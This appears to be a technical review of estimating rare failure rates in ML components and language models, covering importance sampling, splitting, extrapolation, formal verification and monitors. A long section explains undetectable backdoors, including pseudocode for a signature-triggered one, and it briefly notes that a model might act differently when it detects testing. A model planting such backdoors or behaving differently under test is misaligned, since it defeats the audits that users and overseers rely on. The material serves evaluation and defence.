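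Tests of language models are often grouped too, as when an evaluation asks several questions about each passage. Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly. If the questions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same passage, the margin is about 3.2 points. A rival model that scores 92% might look better under the first margin, but the evidence is much weaker under the second. The same applies to prompts written from templates. Sixty variants of each of 50 jailbreaks make 3,000 prompts, but they contain only 50 ideas for an attack. Sampling 60 answers to each of 50 prompts likewise measures those prompts precisely but provides little information about others.

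### When use differs from testing

All of the calculations so far bound the failure rate for the inputs that the tester drew from. If the component meets a different mix in use, a simple bound limits the damage. Let *w* be the largest factor by which any input is more frequent in use than in testing. Each failing input then adds at most *w* times as much to the failure rate in use as it did in testing, so the same holds for the sum:

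```
failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in testing
```

Suppose night scenes make up 1% of the tests and 10% of use, and the night scenes in the tests are typical of those in use. Then *w* is 10. Running 3,000 tests without a failure supports a failure rate of one in 1,000 for the test mix, but only one in 100 for use.

This result is suitably cautious because the 3,000 tests contain only about 30 night scenes. A detector that never fails by day but fails on 10% of night scenes would fail on about one scene in 1,000 in testing but one in 100 in use, where 10% of scenes are at night. It would still have about a 4% chance of passing all 30 night tests.

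A tester who knows the profile can avoid the loss by choosing 300 night scenes and 2,700 day scenes, which restores the claim of one in 1,000 for the average input. But 300 clean tests support only one in 100 for night scenes, and the average is of little use to someone who works night shifts. Strigini and Littlewood make the same point about different users and installations. The average failure rate is useful for predicting the total cost of failures across all of them, but the prediction for a dangerous plant must be specific to that plant's conditions.

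A tester can also reuse results when only the mix of conditions changes. If the tester has measured separate failure rates for day and night, a new city requires only new weights, provided that the detector fails as often as before within each category. This may not hold if a category covers different kinds of scene. Lit streets and unlit country roads both count as night, but if the tests included only lit streets, *w* is infinite for the unlit roads and the bound gives no protection. The bound also fails if the component behaves differently in testing than in use, as a language model might if it detects that it is being tested.

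Small errors in the profile become more serious as the claimed rate falls. Suppose one input in 100,000 shows a situation the testers never thought of, and the detector always fails on it. This adds one in 100,000 to the failure rate. A claim of one in 1,000 is barely affected, but a claim of one in a million is wrong by a factor of more than ten. Three million clean tests would not have revealed the problem, because none of them contained the situation. Comparing data from actual use with the test profile can reveal large differences, but only after the component has entered service.

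The National Academies reach a similar conclusion about novelty detectors, which warn the rest of the system when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers measure how often a detector misses novel objects by withholding some kinds of object from training and checking whether the detector flags them. This error rate is valid only if the withheld objects are representative of the novelties the system will encounter later, an assumption that the committee says nobody can test before deployment. If engineers withhold scooters and wheelchairs and test 1,500 pictures of each, they have run 3,000 tests but covered only two kinds of novelty, both chosen because the engineers already knew about them.

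## How can failures too rare to sample be measured?

Measuring a failure rate takes even more tests than showing that it is below a limit, because the tester has to see failures. An estimate accurate to about 10% needs roughly 100 failures, so measuring a rate of one in a billion would take 100 billion tests. Very low rates can still matter for a heavily used language model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

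Rare-event estimation methods need far fewer samples than direct counting. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution. Multilevel splitting approaches the failures in stages. Extrapolation measures more common cases and extends the trend to the rare failures.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails only when low sun shines through fog. These conditions occur in one input in 10,000, and the detector fails on 10% of those inputs, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A thousand ordinary tests would almost certainly show no failure.

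In importance sampling, the tester draws from a different distribution, the proposal. If half of the 1,000 tests show low sun in fog, about 50 of them should fail. The condition is 5,000 times as common in these tests as in use, so each failure counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure:

```
weight of an input     = (its probability in use) / (its probability under the proposal)
estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failing tests) / (number of tests)
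                       = 50 × (1/5,000) / 1,000
                       = 1 in 100,000
```

The typical error of this estimate is about 14%, and direct sampling would need more than five million tests to match it.

The estimate is also unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every failing input. But an unbiased estimate can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose the detector has a second, unrelated fault that makes it fail on one in 100,000 of all other inputs, so the true failure rate is two in 100,000. Only about 500 of the tests are ordinary inputs, so there is a 99.5% chance that none of them shows the second fault. The tester then reports about one in 100,000, half the true rate. In the other 0.5% of cases, a single failure on an ordinary input, with a weight of about 2, raises the estimate to about one in 500, which is 100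 times the true rate.

The ideal proposal distribution would draw only failing inputs, in the proportions in which they occur in use, and its estimate would have no random error. Constructing it would require already knowing the failure rate, so practical methods try to learn a distribution close to it.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score that shows how close an input is to causing a failure, such as how far the detector's confidence in "pedestrian" has fallen. The procedure has five steps:

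1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the distribution in use and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold that only the 100 inputs closest to failure pass.
3. Discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of those 100.
4. Change each copy at random, many times over, and reject any change that takes it back below the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a stricter threshold, until the threshold is failure itself.

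The random changes have to follow rules that keep the inputs distributed as they are in use, apart from having passed the threshold. The failure probability is then the product of the shares that passed. If a tenth of the inputs pass at each of five levels:

```
failure probability = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

relative error ≈ √(levels × (1 − share) / (share × samples per level))
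               = √(5 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)) ≈ 21%
```

Direct sampling would need about 2.2 million samples for the same accuracy, compared with 5,000 here. The true reduction in network runs is smaller, because the formula assumes that the 1,000 samples at each level are independent. Copies of the same input start out identical and become nearly independent only after many random changes, each of which requires another run of the network.

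Webb and colleagues brought this method to image classifiers in 2018 to estimate the probability that a random change to an image causes a failure. Their score was the margin by which the strongest wrong label beat the right one. They used the adaptive version, in which the scores of the current samples determine each threshold. Their random changes were small steps in pixel values. Text has no equivalent, because replacing one word with another is never a small numerical step, so splitting was hard to transfer to language models.

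### Extrapolation

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how the risk of an unwanted behaviour grows as a model receives more prompts. For each prompt in a small test, they estimate the probability that the model produces the behaviour. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to study how the largest of these probabilities rises with the number of prompts.

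Suppose the worst of 100 prompts causes a failure 1% of the time, the worst of 1,000 does so 2% of the time, and the worst of 10,000 does so 4% of the time. If the risk keeps doubling with every tenfold increase, the worst of a million prompts will cause a failure 16% of the time. A developer can make this forecast before anyone has sent a million prompts, but it fails if users' prompts differ from those in the test, or if a new kind of failure appears only among prompts more extreme than any tested.

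### Random inputs and random outputs

A language model usually samples its words at random, so it has two failure probabilities to measure. One is how often it fails across many inputs, and the other is how often it fails when run repeatedly on the same input.

A model's overall failure rate can be far higher than its failure rate on a typical prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 makes the model fail 1% of the time, and every other prompt makes it fail one time in a billion. The overall failure rate is then about one in 100,000, but a tester who perfectly measures the failure rate on a typical prompt will get one in a billion.

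### Methods that draw random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) set a problem that later researchers adopted as a benchmark. A small model reads a random text and outputs its highest-scoring token. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs one particular token. The token is harmless, and its true probability can be estimated from about 4.3 billion runs.

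Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for texts that produce the target token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the activations for each text into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different texts. Activations from 65,536 texts give about 4.3 billion combinations. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

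*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the same problem. It takes the random steps in the last layer's activations, which are continuous, and so avoids the difficulty with text. The score is the target token's margin over the highest-ranked other token. The steps have to follow some distribution of activations, and the paper fits one with heavier tails than a normal distribution. The method therefore estimates the event's probability under the fitted distribution, not the real one, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text.

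Comparing such estimates is awkward, because they cover four orders of magnitude and some of them are exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu therefore designed a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average for an honest best estimate. It stays finite when the estimate is zero, and the user can choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. On the even setting, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high. On the cautious setting, it costs nearly five times as much, and an estimate 1,000 times too low costs about 170 times as much as one 1,000 times too high. The table shows the average penalties, where lower is better:

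| Model | Even: splitting | Even: QLD | Cautious: splitting | Cautious: QLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

The ranking reverses because QLD usually overestimates, while splitting's estimates are closer on average but occasionally far too low. Overestimating is the safer error when the number is used to decide whether a model is safe. The two importance sampling methods did much worse, with penalties between 225 and 707 on the even setting, because they often found no text that produced the token and returned zero.

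The advantage of splitting on the even setting is also less certain than it appears in the table. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four occurrences, so the "true" value is uncertain by about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the least reliable targets, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD there.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling on school arithmetic problems. It turns each problem into a template with slots for names and numbers, which gives about 100,000 versions per template. The model answers a version several times, and a wrong majority answer or a tied vote counts as a failure.

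They learn the proposal with the cross-entropy method. At first, every value for a slot is equally likely. After each batch, the tool shifts the probabilities towards the values that appeared in failures, so after ten rounds it draws mostly problems on which the model tends to fail. This works well when failures cluster. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The largest reduction in testing was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit, where the method needed 156 times fewer tests than direct sampling for the same precision. On a problem about popcorn, where the same model failed more often and its failures were more evenly spread, the method needed almost as many tests as direct sampling.

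"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The lowest failure rate Kim and colleagues measured was 17 times higher than that. For some combinations of model and template, they saw no failures, so they had no examples from which to learn a proposal.

### Methods that draw random outputs to one input

For a fixed prompt, importance sampling needs a proposal that generates text. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use a copy of the model as the proposal and adjust its weights until the event becomes common. Each text's correction factor is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the original model gives each of 50 tokens a probability 10% higher than the copy does, the correction factor is 1.1<sup>50</sup>,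 or about 117, and a few such texts can dominate the estimate.

The training therefore rewards the copy for moving towards the event and penalises it for choosing its next token differently from the original. The tool strengthens the penalty whenever the correction factors in a batch become too uneven.

Yang and colleagues tested this mainly on harmless events, such as whether a particular token appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens. They could check the results because the original model gives that token's probability at every step. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability from every run, even if the token never appears. The reference values for the rarest events had an uncertainty of only about 1%.

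For tokens with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in a 50-token text, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate that probability within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Even with training included, the method used about 950 times less computation. The training isn't worthwhile for common events. To estimate an event with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, the method used about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling.

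The savings also shrank for more complicated events. When three given tokens all had to appear, in any order, the largest saving was a factor of 11, because the copy has to cover every possible order.

Liu and colleagues use a weighted ensemble method, borrowed from molecular simulation, that doesn't require training a proposal. It resembles splitting but doesn't discard everything below a threshold. Suppose a tool generates 100 texts at once, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few words, it sorts them into 98 ordinary beginnings and two that seem more likely to lead to the failure. It then gives each group 50 places, copying the two promising beginnings and dropping many of the ordinary ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so each ordinary text now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each promising one has 0.02/50 = 0.0004. The original model continues all 100 texts, and the tool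 regroups them at regular intervals. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the texts that fail.

This estimate is unbiased however the tool groups the texts, but poor groups make it less precise. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model continues a given opening with toxic text, which happens about once in 80,000 times. The best grouping in their main comparison sorted texts by the model's activations at first, and later by a toxicity score. It was as precise as direct sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was only as precise as direct sampling with 0.38 times as many samples. The two rival methods with learned proposals were also less precise than direct sampling, equivalent to using about 0.5 and 0.6 times as many samples.

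Liu and colleagues also report that the average estimates of their best versions differed from the true probability by 1% to 4%. These small differences are weak evidence of accuracy, because the "true" value is itself an estimate, based on 13 toxic stories in about a million, and is uncertain by about 28%.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) combines extrapolation with importance sampling. The method compares a model before and after fine-tuning that should make a failure rarer. In the main example, the model has to write a function that compares two secret codes and whose running time reveals nothing about them. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Typically, neither version of the model fails in 2,000 runs.

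ALE places the two models on a line, with the fine-tuned model at −1 and the original at 0. Positions above 0 continue the change from the fine-tuned model to the original, so the failure becomes more common. At position 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. Along part of this line, the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly straight, so a rate and a slope are enough to extrapolate back:

```
estimated rate at position b = (rate at 4.5) × e^(slope × (b − 4.5))
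```

The tool estimates the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate from the same 124 failures. For each failure, it calculates how quickly the logarithm of that failure's probability changes along the line, then averages the results. To decide where to measure, the tool uses a quick preliminary scan of how far the model's outputs have moved from the original's, which doesn't require anyone to label failures.

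Small errors in the slope matter because the extrapolation extends far beyond the data. If the slope were 1.7, the fine-tuned model would fail about once in 95,000 times. If the slope were 10% steeper, it would fail about once in 240,000.

The table compares the five methods. The error column uses each study's own measure, so the entries are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Random part | Models | Lowest probability | Cost of an estimate | Error |
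|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: importance sampling | Inputs | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1 in 5,900 | From about the same number of tests as direct sampling to 156 times fewer | About 1% in most cases |
| Parulekar and Liu: splitting | Inputs | Transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers | 1 in a billion | About 7 minutes per token for the 2-layer model (QLD: 1.3 seconds) | Typically a factor of 5 to 1,300, in a test that included known hard cases |
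| Yang and colleagues: importance sampling | Outputs | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | 1 in a billion | 38,400 texts for training, then 128 | Within a factor of 15 in 95% of attempts, on average, for GPT-2's rarest events |
| Liu and colleagues: weighted ensemble | Outputs | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 80,000 | 14,336 texts | About 160% of the true value in a single run |
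| Reichherzer and colleagues: extrapolation and importance sampling | Outputs | Qwen3-8B | About 1 in 100,000 | Up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, plus the scan | Within a factor of 3 for 37 of 41 targets |

All these models are small by the standards of late 2026. The lowest probabilities also come from the simplest events, the appearance of a single token, because researchers can check those. In Liu and colleagues' main results for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in their study, the rarest kind of harmful answer occurred about once in 400 times, which is often enough to measure by direct sampling.

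### Failures that give no warning

All these methods need something to guide them towards the failure, such as a score, a signal for training the proposal, or a trend. Suppose a pedestrian detector has two faults, each causing one failure in 100,000 inputs. In thickening fog, its confidence falls gradually until it misses the pedestrian. With a particular pattern on a coat, it misses the pedestrian abruptly, although nearly identical patterns leave its confidence at 99%. Splitting keeps the inputs with the lowest confidence, so it finds the fog failures but discards the inputs that could lead to the coat failures. It will almost always estimate a failure rate of about one in 100,000, half the true rate. Someone who deliberately hides a trigger in a model creates a fault of the second kind.

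Repeating the estimate does not reveal the error. Parulekar and Liu estimated 264 probabilities five times each, including 24 that they chose because splitting had badly underestimated them. The five estimates for a token typically agreed to within about 25%, but many estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in the errors.

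Much of the underestimation came from the assumed distribution of activations. On the hardest set of texts, Parulekar and Liu tried several distributions on 12 tokens. With a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, while none were that far off with the heaviest-tailed distribution they tried. A tester working on a real failure would not know the true probability, so they could not tell which distribution to trust.

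The proposal used by Yang and colleagues has the same problem. The copy may learn a few ways of producing the event and miss the rest. The batch then lacks the texts that would have large correction factors, so the factors in it are similar and look falsely reassuring. Yang and colleagues say the factors they observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Their main experiments also made the search easy, since the training signal was the probability of the token that defined the event.

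One suggestion is to base the signal on a step that every failure must include. For example, an AI agent that destroys important data has to issue a delete command, so a proposal distribution that makes delete commands more common can produce all such failures. It will also produce many harmless deletions, but these only waste samples. A signal that misses some failures is worse, because the estimate will probably be too low. Such a step is hard to find for a failure that nobody has described yet.

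Liu and colleagues measured how much a narrow proposal can miss. They trained two rival methods to find stories above a strict toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold, which raised the true probability from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Estimates from the rival methods' existing samples captured only about 40% of the new probability. The weighted ensemble's estimate was within 14% of it, because all the ensemble's texts come from the original model and it keeps following the ordinary ones.

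ALE shows a similar pattern. Reichherzer and colleagues both extrapolate from the failures and reweight them by importance sampling. Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure takes a single form. For whole functions, where the failure takes several forms and the sample may miss some, reweighting produced large errors that extrapolation avoided. A tester with both estimates can treat a large disagreement as a warning, but agreement does not rule out a form of failure that both miss.

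### Which results are upper bounds?

A safety claim needs an upper bound on the failure rate, but most of these methods provide only an estimate. Parulekar and Liu say that their results are not certified bounds. ALE's extrapolation and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues also depend on a trend that nobody can verify for failures too rare to sample.

The unbiased methods do provide a lower bound on the failure rate. Their estimates are never negative and average to the true rate, so an estimate can exceed 20 times that rate in at most 5% of repetitions. A tester who gets an estimate of one in 100,000 can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is at least one in two million. This applies to the importance sampling of Yang and colleagues and to the weighted ensemble. There is no similar upper bound, because an unbiased estimate can be far too low almost every time, as it was for the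 detector with an unrelated second fault.

Kim and colleagues come closest to an upper bound. They mix the learned proposal with the original distribution so that, for example, at least a tenth of the draws are ordinary ones and no correction factor can exceed 10. Standard inequalities could then give an upper bound that is valid whatever the failures look like. Instead, they compute confidence intervals from a bell-curve approximation, which is reliable only when the sample contains enough failures of every important kind. They checked the intervals against the true rate, which must be known for this check, on 100 sets of samples, and reported savings only for settings where at least 98% of the intervals contained it.

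Where Kim and colleagues saw no failures, they used the exact bound for direct sampling and reported an upper limit of 5.3 failures in a million at 99% confidence. This limit assumes a million independent tests, but to save computation they drew each model's answers repeatedly from a stored collection. The largest votes by Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 16 answers each, and the collection held 16 answers to each of about 100,000 problems. That is enough for only about 100,000 independent votes, which would support a limit of about 53 in a million.

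Mixing ordinary draws with those from the learned proposal makes it possible to bound the rate of failures that the proposal never leads to, but this takes more tests than direct sampling. If a tenth of the draws are ordinary, only that tenth can reveal such a failure. After *n* tests in which it does not appear, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 30/*n*, compared with 3/*n* for direct sampling, so the same guarantee takes ten times as many tests.

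## Can testing show that unintended behaviour is absent?

Every failure rate depends on a requirement, because a failure is an output that breaks one. Aviation wants coverage to support a broader conclusion, that a program does nothing beyond its requirements. A clean test run can sound like evidence for that conclusion too, but people who discuss test results often run four different claims together:

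| Claim | Example for a pedestrian detector | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| No failure was seen | It found the pedestrian in all 3,000 test pictures | The test record |
| Failures are rarer than *p* | It misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 in its operational profile, with 95% confidence | A random sample from the right profile and a reliable oracle |
| One written property holds for all inputs | No change of up to 0.01 per pixel to a given picture alters the answer | A mathematical proof |
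| Nothing unintended exists | It does only what its developers meant it to do | A complete statement of what they meant, and a proof that the network follows it |

A detector can satisfy any of the first three and still do something nobody intended. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every picture, even pictures of empty streets, is perfectly robust, because no change to the pixels alters its answer. Another that misses everybody wearing a particular rare coat may still miss fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000.

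A tester can call an output unintended only by comparing it with some statement of what the developers intended. If a classifier labels a dog in the snow as a bear, the tester sees the mistake because a person has labelled the picture "dog". But the classifier may also rely on the snow when it correctly labels a bear, and comparing labels won't reveal this. If nobody has decided whether a pedestrian detector should react to a life-size photograph of a person on a bus shelter, the tester can't count either response as a failure, and testing more pictures won't change that.

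Some components have a complete statement of their intended behaviour. The networks in the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, for example, replace a conventional version only to save memory or computing time, and that version gives the right answer for every input. Cofer suggests that engineers may be able to show that such a network adds no unintended behaviour. They can also test a simple component over its whole domain at high resolution. Five inputs with 100 values each give ten billion combinations, which take under three hours to test at a million per second. If the system rounds each input to one of the tested values first, the network never receives an untested input.

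Testing cannot cover every photograph a pedestrian detector might receive, because there are far too many. A complete specification isn't available either, because one that gave the right answer for every photograph would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

### A backdoor that no test can find

A dishonest developer can produce a network that passes every feasible test and still contains behaviour that its owner never wanted. One example is a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's answer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their forms, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval. The classifier would be as accurate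 on the bank's test data as one trained honestly.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one by running it on inputs the algorithm chooses. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two even with all the weights and the training data.

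The black-box construction uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker treats part of the input as the message and another part as the signature:

```
def backdoored(image):
    message, signature = split(image)   # signature: the lowest bits of 256 pixels
    if is_valid(message, signature, public_key):
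        return attackers_choice
    else:
        return original(image)
```

The eye cannot see a change in the lowest bit of a pixel. If each message has exactly one valid 256-bit signature, a random image triggers the backdoor with probability about 10<sup>−77</sup>. A tester who had run a billion random images a second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in 10<sup>50</sup> of triggering it. The tester could truthfully report that they saw no failures and that failures are extraordinarily rare.

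A cleverer search does not help, because finding a valid signature without the key would break the signature scheme. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

In ordinary software, a coverage report would show that the line returning the attacker's choice had never run, as with the workshop routine in the brake program. A network has no such line, although Goldwasser and colleagues show that a shallow network can perform some signature checks. They do not try to hide the check from someone who studies the weights, so inspection might reveal this backdoor even though testing does not.

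### Backdoors that survive inspection

The white-box proof covers a much narrower kind of network. In a random Fourier feature network, the training algorithm draws the weights of a single hidden layer at random from a bell curve, never changes them, and trains only the output weights *w*:

```
answer = sign of the sum over hidden neurons i of
         w_i × cos(2π × (g_i · x + b_i))
```

The attacker uses the correct algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. The weights *g* still look like draws from a bell curve, but they share a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to the input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum then changes sign too, and the answer flips.

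Goldwasser and colleagues prove that detecting the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. They give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, based instead on the assumption that a problem called sparse PCA is hard.

This result limits what any certificate can achieve. Suppose an ideal training method always produced classifiers that no small change to the input could fool. If the method has an undetectable backdoor, an attacker can produce a classifier that looks the same but can be fooled near every input. Any efficient procedure that rejects the backdoored classifiers must then reject the robust ones as well.

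The original backdoor is undetectable, but its owner gains little from it. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an attacker without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

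Later researchers extended the proofs to other networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) also covers language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use, and networks without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs too. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) applies the sparse PCA approach to image classifiers that are already trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern image classifiers, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe its evidence of resistance to defences as empirical.

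| Construction | What the auditor may see | Networks covered | Undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random cosines | Everything | One hidden layer with random weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU | Everything | One hidden layer with random weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
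| Bogdanov and colleagues | Everything | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Nothing about computing power |

Bogdanov and colleagues' network can have many layers, but it must meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must keep small changes small and large changes large, within limits. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, as pixel values are.

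The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same probability distribution, so an auditor can't reliably tell them apart even with unlimited computing power. If the two distributions differ by 10%, an auditor shown one network, equally likely to be either kind, can identify it correctly at most 55% of the time.

Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs. The trainer who planted the backdoor knows one of these pairs, but nobody else can find one efficiently. The backdoor therefore adds no extra mechanism to the weights for an auditor to find.

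### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The bank in the example could demand proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the bank could supply itself. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even this proof helps only a customer who knows exactly which algorithm to request, not one who is paying for expertise.

Further training may not remove a backdoor, because an attacker can provably convert any network into one that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

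Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, removes a backdoor if the noise is larger than the change that triggers it. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that takes a larger change to trigger.

A stronger reply came from a team that included two of the original researchers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove some backdoors without finding out whether they exist. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and makes three calls to the program:

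```
a = P(x + u)
b = P(y − u)
answer = P(a + b)        # (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y
```

The probability that all three calls are correct is about 61%, whatever *x* and *y* are. Repeating this 101 times with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error to about 1% or less. Corrupting the answer to one particular sum doesn't help an attacker, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

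The method works only when the correct answers to different inputs are related in a known way. The proofs cover tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes shallow decision trees). They assume nothing about the network itself, but it isn't clear that the label "pedestrian" is close to any of these functions of the pixels. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

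Attackers who can only poison training data also have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who install a trigger rule through the labels of training examples. Because training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can reconstruct it by running the same training. Attackers can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

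Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with the proof. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which access to the weights doesn't provide.

All these results concern backdoors that somebody designed. They do not show that accidental behaviour, such as relying on snow, is equally hard to find.

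### Proving one property for every input

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. Suppose that the toy network's inputs lie between 0 and 1 and its output is h1 + h2, which measures how far the inputs disagree. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A solver starts by calculating the range of each neuron, and splits the problem into cases if the ranges are too loose:

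```
all inputs:  x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 ≤ 1
             x2 − x1 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 ≤ 1
             output ≤ 2                              (too loose)

h1 on:       x1 > x2, so h2 = 0 and output = x1 − x2 ≤ 1
h1 off:      x1 ≤ x2, so h1 = 0 and output = x2 − x1 ≤ 1
```

The first estimate is loose because it allows for h1 and h2 both being on, which can't happen. Within each case, the network is linear and the bound is exact, so checking two cases covers infinitely many inputs. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.9, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as (1, 0), where the output is 1.

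The number of cases can double with every neuron, but good solvers avoid most of them by tightening the ranges. Tighter ranges can show that a neuron is always on, so the solver doesn't need to split it, or that a case already satisfies the property, so the solver can stop working on it.

Cofer describes a study that used the solver Marabou to examine a Boeing collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). The study confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction when they are less than 2,750 metres apart. However, the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. If distance varies continuously, a random test almost never lands exactly on that minimum.

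Proving one property doesn't establish another that the engineers didn't write down. Turning away once also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart for the whole encounter.

An annual competition tests such tools on larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, led by α,β-CROWN, which calculates ranges on graphics processors and splits cases when necessary. The benchmarks include ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons each, and VGG-16, a photograph classifier with about 138 million weights.

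The larger figure doesn't mean that a tool can prove any property of VGG-16 an engineer wants, because a typical question is only whether small changes to one picture can alter the network's answer. A tool's benchmark score is also relative to the best tool's, so a tool can get the full 100 points while leaving most of the questions undecided. The time limits for all the questions in a benchmark can total no more than six hours.

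The language for stating properties also limits which ones can be checked. The competition's older format couldn't express a property that compares two runs of a network, such as "a higher sensor reading never lowers the alarm level", but a version released in 2026 can.

The network that a solver analyses also differs from the program that runs. Solvers often assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In 2026, the organisers put a counterexample in a separate category if its output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on such borderline cases can depend on the software that runs the network.

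### A monitor and a backup

Engineers can also accept that the network may have unintended behaviour and prevent that behaviour from causing harm. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, written for NASA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) want evidence that a component performs its intended function correctly and doesn't contribute to a failure of the aircraft. Engineers can list the ways an aircraft may fail, but not everything a network might do.

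In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the network while it operates and switches to a simpler backup when necessary. Cofer distinguishes monitors by what they check:

- inputs, for conditions in which the network is known to do badly
- activations, for patterns linked to poor performance
- outputs, for values outside set limits
- the state of the whole system, such as the aircraft's position on the runway.

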